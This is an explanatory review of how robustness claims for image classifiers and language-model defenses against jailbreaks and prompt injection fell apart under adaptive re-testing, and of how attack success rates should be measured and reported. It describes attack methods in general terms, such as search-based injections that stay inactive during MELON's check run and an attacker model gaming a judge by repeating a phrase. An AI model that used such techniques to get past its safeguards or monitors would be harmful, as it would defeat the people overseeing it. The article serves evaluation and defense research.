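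A claim of this kind goes out of date as attackers improve. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker raised successes against Gemini 4 Argon from 0 to 13 without increasing the number of queries. The budget also has to include attempts by everyone who might share a result. If each campaign has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent campaigns have a 95% chance of producing at least one working attack, and whoever finds it may publish it.

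Attackers can also develop their attacks on other systems. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one web agent and tried them, unchanged, on two other agents protected by the same defenses. The pages succeeded 84 to 95% of the time on average, depending on the agent. A limit on queries to the deployed system would not have stopped an attacker who did all the searching on another system.

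## Which published robustness numbers failed to hold up, and why?

Researchers who re-test published defenses usually find them weaker than reported, often by tens of percentage points, mostly because the original attacks were too weak. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have been checking each other's work on them the longest.

### Defenses that hid their gradients

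In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's program of a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers who know the whole classifier. Seven of them deprived the attacker of useful gradients but did not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

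Thermometer encoding, for example, converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally to get the classifier's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. For steps that only clean up the image, it was often enough to compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

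In its original test, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training a classifier on adversarial examples) had 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the model, but only 67% against altered images made for a different model. An attacker with full access can use those images too, so even by the original results, the true figure could not be above 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself.

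Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its creators tested it against attacks on a few fixed resizing and padding patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging gradients over random draws, even though they counted an altered image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

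They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as an attack that does no better when allowed larger changes. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every way of hiding gradients, so a weak defense can still pass the checklist.

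### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 such defenses from three leading conferences and broke all of them using only known techniques. One defense's team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one.

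One of the 13 defenses combined several networks with error-correcting codes. Its accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change every color value by half its range. A change of that size can turn any image plain gray, so no classifier could be that accurate against an effective attack. The defense's creators nevertheless cited the curve showing accuracy at each attack size as evidence of robustness. The measured accuracy was too high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and improved the attack in a few other ways, which cut the accuracy under the usual limit from 57% to less than 5%.

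Another defense, k-winners-take-all, hides gradients by design. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so the output jumps when the image changes even slightly. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image smoothed out these jumps and reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

A third defense used random numbers and mislabeled even *unaltered* images 5 to 10% of the time, so simple resubmission could also beat it.

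*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that testers can run on any classifier without tuning. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack yielded a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. In all nine tests of randomized defenses, robust accuracy was also lower than published, by more than ten points in seven of them.

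Sampling error can't explain drops of this size. On a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of robust accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Sampling error would also have raised about as many figures as it lowered.

AutoAttack can also be too weak. It left a version of k-winners-take-all with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% after the tailored attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) made some progress on automating adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued was impossible, with a tool that assembles an attack for each defense from known parts. The tool clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples.

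### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification cleans an image in many small steps, and computing a gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory. The paper introducing DiffPure, a well-known version, therefore used a method that saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead replaced the many small steps with a few large ones when computing the gradient, so that it could be computed directly. With the new gradients, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8%.

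AutoAttack, by then the usual standard, was less effective than the simpler attack that Lee and Kim recommend, which averages over the defense's randomness. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy. For SODEF, which doesn't use diffusion, Lee and Kim found a robust accuracy of 49.3%, lower than the 53.7% of the same classifier without the defense.

Later re-tests of DiffPure all indicate that the original figure was too high, but their estimates differ. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.9%, *ADBM* (2024) 45.8% and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) 56.0%. Lee and Kim used 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. Chance could explain a one-point difference between samples of that size, but hardly a ten-point difference, so the attacks or settings must have differed.

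In *TARO* (2026), a DiffPure variant scores 0% against an attack that makes smooth changes people hardly notice. The attack isn't bound by the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the result doesn't refute a claim about changes within that limit.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent. In every row, the attacker could change each color value by about 3% of its range.

| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Source of the re-test |
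|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Tramèr and colleagues |
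| JEM-10 (an energy model) | 47.6 | 9.9 | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.0 | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5 | 59.5 | Croce and Hein |
| DiffPure | 70.6 | 46.9 | *DiffAttack* |
| GDMP (diffusion purification) | 75.6 | 24.1 | Lee and Kim |
| DISCO (another purification method) | 47.2 | 0 | Lee and Kim |

*Yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense that a top security conference had accepted. Carlini changed one line of code to fix a bug in the creators' test, and the accuracy fell to 0%. The creators then added a component that was not in their paper, and he broke the new version by changing one more line. They told him they were working on another fix. Each fix creates a new defense, so neither the published figure nor the old attack applies to it.

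### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which did for language models what Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers. It covers 12 defenses of four types: added instructions, training on known attacks, separate models that filter text, and checks that rely on a secret. For most of these defenses, their creators had reported attack success rates near zero.

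All the attacks work by repeatedly proposing prompts, scoring the results and revising the best ones. The team automated this cycle in three ways: with gradients, with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and with an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new prompts. It also ran a contest in which over 500 people attacked by hand for $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work.

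MetaSecAlign, a model Meta trained against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. The search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed against the search on 100% of harmful requests. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON works. With that information, the success rate rose to 95%, because the search wrote injections that stay inactive during the second run.

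The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR), as a percentage of scenarios, for a fixed attack template and for the search. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard is a filter.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
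| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini with no defense in place, so even a useless defense tested against it on that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate.

The team reports an ASR above 90% for most of the defenses, but the result depends on the model. In the full comparison of seven defenses on four models, the search reached 90% in 14 of the 28 pairs. On GPT-5 Mini it succeeded in 47 to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defense, and the team expects that a larger budget would break that model too. PIGuard held up best overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

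The team warns against comparing the figures for different defenses, because it mostly kept each defense's original test. An attack on Circuit Breakers succeeds if it gets the model to help with a harmful request, while an attack on StruQ, another defense in the study, succeeds if it makes the model print a particular phrase.

The contest figures need even more care. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of the search. Of the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in about 75%. The contest also tested each defense with only one user task and one injected task. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), but different people may have attacked the two versions with different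 amounts of effort, so this doesn't show that the filter helps attackers.

### Later tests of the same defenses

Other researchers have also broken several of these defenses. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defenses, including MELON and Data Sentinel (another of the 12), and wrote attacks that raised the ASR by up to 50–60%. He et al. found adaptive ASRs of up to 50% for a group that includes PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. That is well below the 71 to 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but He et al. used smaller models and different attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan et al. had bypassed eight prompt-injection defenses earlier in 2025, with success rates above 50%.

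Adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones against newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven AI agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Claude Sonnet 5. After up to 64 attempts, with revisions in between, the rates rose to 65% and 31%, reversing the ranking of the two models.

Some of the increase could come from repetition alone. If attempts are independent and succeed 0.5% of the time on average, 64 attempts per task would produce at least one success on at most about 27% of tasks, so the revisions must have helped against GPT-5.5. For Sonnet 5, the limit by the same calculation is 73%, so repetition could account for the whole increase.

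### Attacks whose own numbers shrink

Published attacks can also succeed less often when repeated, and the most common statistical reason is that they were selected after succeeding by luck. Suppose someone tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of working. About 50 work, and the person publishes those. When a reader tries the 50 prompts, each still has a 5% chance of working, so only two or three do. The measured success rate falls from 100% to 5% even though the model hasn't changed.

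Real collections probably mix good prompts with lucky ones. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts work 80% of the time and the rest 2%, about 36 succeed on the first try, and more than half of these are weak prompts that got lucky. About 13 of the 36 succeed again on a second try. Nearly all of those 13 are strong prompts, and about 78% of the 13 succeed on a third try. Retesting once therefore removes most of the lucky prompts, and a developer who sees a collection's success rate fall from 100% to 37% can't attribute the drop to a patch on that evidence alone. The same kind of selection may also explain why Best-of-N prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time.

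Researchers also get exaggerated results when they compare many methods and report the best. If 20 attacks all have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 30% and each is tested on its own sample of 50 goals, the highest measured ASR will be about 42% on average. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a defense under the same conditions, the lowest measured ASR will be about 18% on average. New tests of the selected attack and defense will give about 30%.

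The remedy is to choose the altered image with one set of trials and measure how often it works with another. Requiring ten successes in ten trials, as Athalye and colleagues did, is also a good safeguard. If the trials are independent and run after the choice, ten successes show with 95% confidence that the image works at least 74% of the time. An image that works half the time would pass about once in 1,000 tests.

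Reported attack success rates also fall when someone checks the judge, as happened with the attack that translates requests into little-spoken languages. An automated attacker can learn to exploit the judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker model got high scores against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

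### Which failures would a larger sample have caught?

| Cause | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | A fixed template against MELON | An attack designed for the defense |
| Broken gradient | DiffPure, thermometer encoding | Better gradients, or an attack that uses none |
| Wrong judge | High scores for a repeated phrase | People who read the responses |
| Small sample | One pair of tasks per defense in the contest | More tasks |
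| Selection | Fifty lucky prompts out of 1,000 | Fresh trials of the chosen prompts |
| Changed model | A template too old to break an undefended model | The same attack without the defense |

Small samples and selection both cause statistical errors, but collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the errors from small samples. Searching over more prompts makes selection worse, because if 10,000 prompts each work 5% of the time, trying each one once yields about 500 successes by chance. A judge that mislabels responses causes measurement error, and more trials only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

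The largest drops on record in published robustness numbers, for both image and language models, come from evaluations whose attacks were too weak or had bad gradients. In these cases, a larger sample makes the wrong figure look more certain. The fixed injections in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against GPT-5.5 on five of 1,024 tasks, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but the revised injections succeeded on 65%.

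Small samples mostly cause smaller disagreements. Kurakin and colleagues ran two attacks on the same 80 scenarios used in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A publicly available attack broke two scenarios, and their own attack broke six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Figures that held

Adversarial training is the main success among image defenses. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its reported 47% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered it by only three points. The most robust models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 all used variations of this method. Still, 47% accuracy means that attacks succeed on more than half of the images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists other limits: the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of change left out of training.

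Training on attacks has worked less well for language models than for image models. *The Attacker Moves Second* offers an explanation. For the image models that held up, each training step searches for new adversarial examples against the current version of the model. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained on attacks that were prepared in advance or found with weak methods, and this training did not generalize to new attacks.

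The team did not test defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a harder test for CaMeL and similar systems, in which the attacker knows the defense's rules and tries to fake where data came from and to talk users into approving harmful actions.

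A proven lower bound limits how far a reported robust accuracy can fall. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the most robust model that Croce and Hein tested had a reported robust accuracy of 96.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 94.0%. The model's creators had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.3%, so no future attack within the same perturbation limit can lower the figure by more than another 0.7 points.

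## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they estimate the same quantity and both measurements are valid. Chouldechova and colleagues set out these two conditions and argue that published jailbreak comparisons often fail to meet them. Comparing ASRs that estimate different quantities is like comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which is misleading however many patients are in each group.

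An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attacker achieves a goal. That probability depends on which goals are included, how the attack works, what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts each goal gets, how the tester combines those attempts, and what counts as success. A comparison of two defenses should therefore change only the defense.

### One response against the best of 392

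Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from Huang et al., who compared their own attack with GCG on Llama 2 13B. GCG searches automatically for a suffix that weakens refusals. Huang et al. ran it for 500 steps on each request, tested one response to the final suffix, and got an ASR of 31%. Their own attack leaves the request unchanged and samples eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, such as different temperatures. A scoring model then picks the most promising of the 392 responses for the judge. This attack had an ASR of 89%, and Huang et al. concluded that it was more effective.

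But 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 31% is the share for which a single response does. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the suffixes it produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of decoding settings by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, on two sizes of Llama 2. The ASR per response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value on others, and a small chance per try often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

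Baselines can be unfair in the same way. Chu et al. gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request and compared them with plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests had an ASR of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times at a temperature of 2, the ASR was 83%. The best of the 17 methods reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. An attacker can set the temperature that high only if the provider allows it. Still, anyone who proposes an attack with many attempts should show that it beats repeating the plain request equally often.

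### Harmless requests and uneven judges

An ASR of 31% for plain requests may also mean that some of the requests were not harmful. The set from Chu et al. includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The reported ASR for its political activities category was over 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allows. Answering allowed requests raises a model's ASR on such a set without making the model less safe.

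A judge's errors can make two equally safe models appear to have different ASRs. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. On model A, it labels 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. On model B, it labels 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

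Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two popular judges on 5.3 million responses. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by model and by attack, reaching about 25 percentage points for some attacks. It differed even among four models derived from the same original. They suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defense. A sample that size would probably reveal a difference between false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%, but not between 1% and 2%, a difference that matters more when attacks rarely succeed.

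### Small test sets and small details

Common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use just 40 or 50 of them. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. Using a subset also means that anyone who wants a fair comparison later has to rerun the older methods on the new subset.

Small choices in the code could also lead two papers to report quite different rates for the same attack on the same model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template around the prompt, the characters allowed in the suffix and the precision of the model's numbers. Without a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it was 47%.

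They also want every defense's attack success rate published next to the share of harmless requests the defended model refuses, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

Beyer and colleagues give several arguments against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per request, so larger test sets could shut out university groups. Large effects show up even in small samples. On a general knowledge test, 100 well-chosen questions can predict the score on more than 15,000. Automated judges are flawed but improving, and nothing else is practical at this scale. Image generation advanced quickly despite poor metrics.

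The argument about large effects is correct, as the arithmetic below shows. The other arguments help less with strong defenses, because if attacks succeed 1% of the time, only about one of 100 randomly chosen requests will succeed. Image generation is also a less relevant example than the field of adversarial examples, where Beyer and colleagues themselves blame the lack of progress partly on faulty evaluations.

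### How many trials does a comparison take?

Suppose two defenses have true ASRs of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a team runs *n* independent trials on each. The difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual two-sided 5% level, the team needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

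*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In every row of this table, one defense has half the ASR of the other.

| True ASRs | Independent trials per defense |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Fifty-five requests are enough to show that a defense halves an ASR of 50%, but strong defenses are hard to rank. A team can show that a rate is below 1% with 299 trials in which no attack succeeds, yet it needs 4,670 trials per defense to tell 1% from 0.5%, and more if the prompts resemble each other.

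Static attacks may produce very few successes to compare. In the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, AI4I (2026) confirmed success rates of at most 0.2% for static attacks, with about 50,000 attempts on each model. Detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 independent trials per model.

Kaur calculated how likely a one-sided test is to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% on each of eight widely used test suites. The chance is 23% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 19% for HarmBench, which has 400. It ranges from 15% to 59% across all eight, but the suites at both extremes don't measure attacks: one tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. Half the suites have enough prompts to detect a drop from 8% to 4%. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates,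 so it doesn't rank the suites by quality.

Kaur also found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ from each other about as much as either set differs from ordinary users' queries. An ASR on one set is therefore a poor estimate of the ASR on the other.

### Using the same prompts for both defenses

A team can often manage with fewer trials by sending the same prompts to both defenses. Prompts that beat both, or neither, don't help to tell the defenses apart. Let *b* be the share of prompts that beat only the worse defense and *c* the share that beat only the better one. The required number of prompts is then

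*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

The saving depends on how far the successes overlap. The next table again compares ASRs of 1% and 0.5%.

| Share of prompts beating the better defense that also beat the worse one | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (no relation) | 4,670 |
| 50% | 3,130 |
| 80% | 2,190 |
| 100% | 1,560 |

In the last row, about eight prompts will beat only the worse defense, and none will beat only the better one. Six such prompts would be enough for a significant result, because six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time.

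Random responses limit the overlap between the prompts that succeed against each defense. If a prompt works 10% of the time on each defense, a success against one doesn't help predict whether its next attempt against the other will succeed. Pairing results by prompt therefore helps most when each prompt either nearly always works or nearly never does.

Adaptive attacks need a different kind of pairing, because a prompt developed against one defense may fail against another that is no stronger. Evaluators can give the same attacker the same goals and budget against both defenses and let it develop separate prompts for each.

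### Rankings that depend on the attacker

Defenses may rank differently after a hundred attempts than after one, because repeated attempts help an attacker most when all goals are about equally hard. Rankings can also change with the attacker's skill. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 or 3.7 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted prompt injection in slightly more scenarios than Gemini 3.8 Flash. With two stronger attackers, the order reversed. But the gaps were three to five scenarios out of 100, which is less than one standard error if the results are independent. This test therefore doesn't show which model is more robust.

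Letting the attacker remember past strategies made a much larger difference. Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries in 65% of scenarios when it started each one without a list of past strategies, and in 95% when it could build up such a list across scenarios. The model, scenarios and query limit were the same, so a report that gave only those would leave out a condition that changed the success rate by 30 points.

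### How developers state their rates

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate attack success rates by number of attempts, by environment, and by whether safeguards were on. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero after 200 attempts.

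Such figures easily become ambiguous when other people quote them. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes a result from the Fable 5 card as 0.41% "adaptive-attack success" in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. This wording leaves unclear whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of attempts, and all attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the attacker would succeed within 200 attempts in 56% of scenarios.

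OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reports the share of responses that are *not* unsafe, so higher is better. OpenAI tested jailbreaks on a public set of harmful requests after removing those on which all its models were consistently safe. The results can't be compared with scores on the full set, because a filter that removed 80% of the requests would turn an ASR of 2% into 10%. The filter is reasonable for ranking the models used to choose the requests, but it can hide new failures on the requests it removed. OpenAI attributes part of one model's lower score to grader errors. Its prompt injection tests used known attacks.

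OpenAI says in a safety overview that the newer GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. Without the two attack success rates, a reader can't tell whether attacks became half as likely to succeed or a hundredth as likely. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

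Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that Google measures prompt injection with attacks optimized against the model because weak attacks reveal little. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the share of scenarios in which the model resisted attack, at two query limits and without confidence intervals. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios at the higher limit, so attacks succeeded in 34 of 100. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 25% to 44%.

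That 34% and the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 are both for repeated attacks without external safeguards, but the tasks, attackers, attempt limits and definitions of success differ. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Google's model is safer.

### What to publish with a rate

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, several of which readers could calculate from the others. A published ASR is usable if it comes with these facts:

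- the exact model version, its settings and the safeguards that were on
- the goals, including where they came from and how the testers selected or filtered them
- the attack, whether it was static or adaptive, what the attacker knew and could remember, and its budget
- the number of successes and the number of trials, and whether a trial is a response, a goal or a whole campaign
- the number of attempts per goal and how the testers combined them, ideally with the results for each goal
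- the criterion for success, and the judge's error rates on this model and this attack
- a confidence interval that allows for similar prompts and repeated responses, and the rule for when testing stopped
- the same attack's success rate without the defense, and the share of harmless requests refused with and without it
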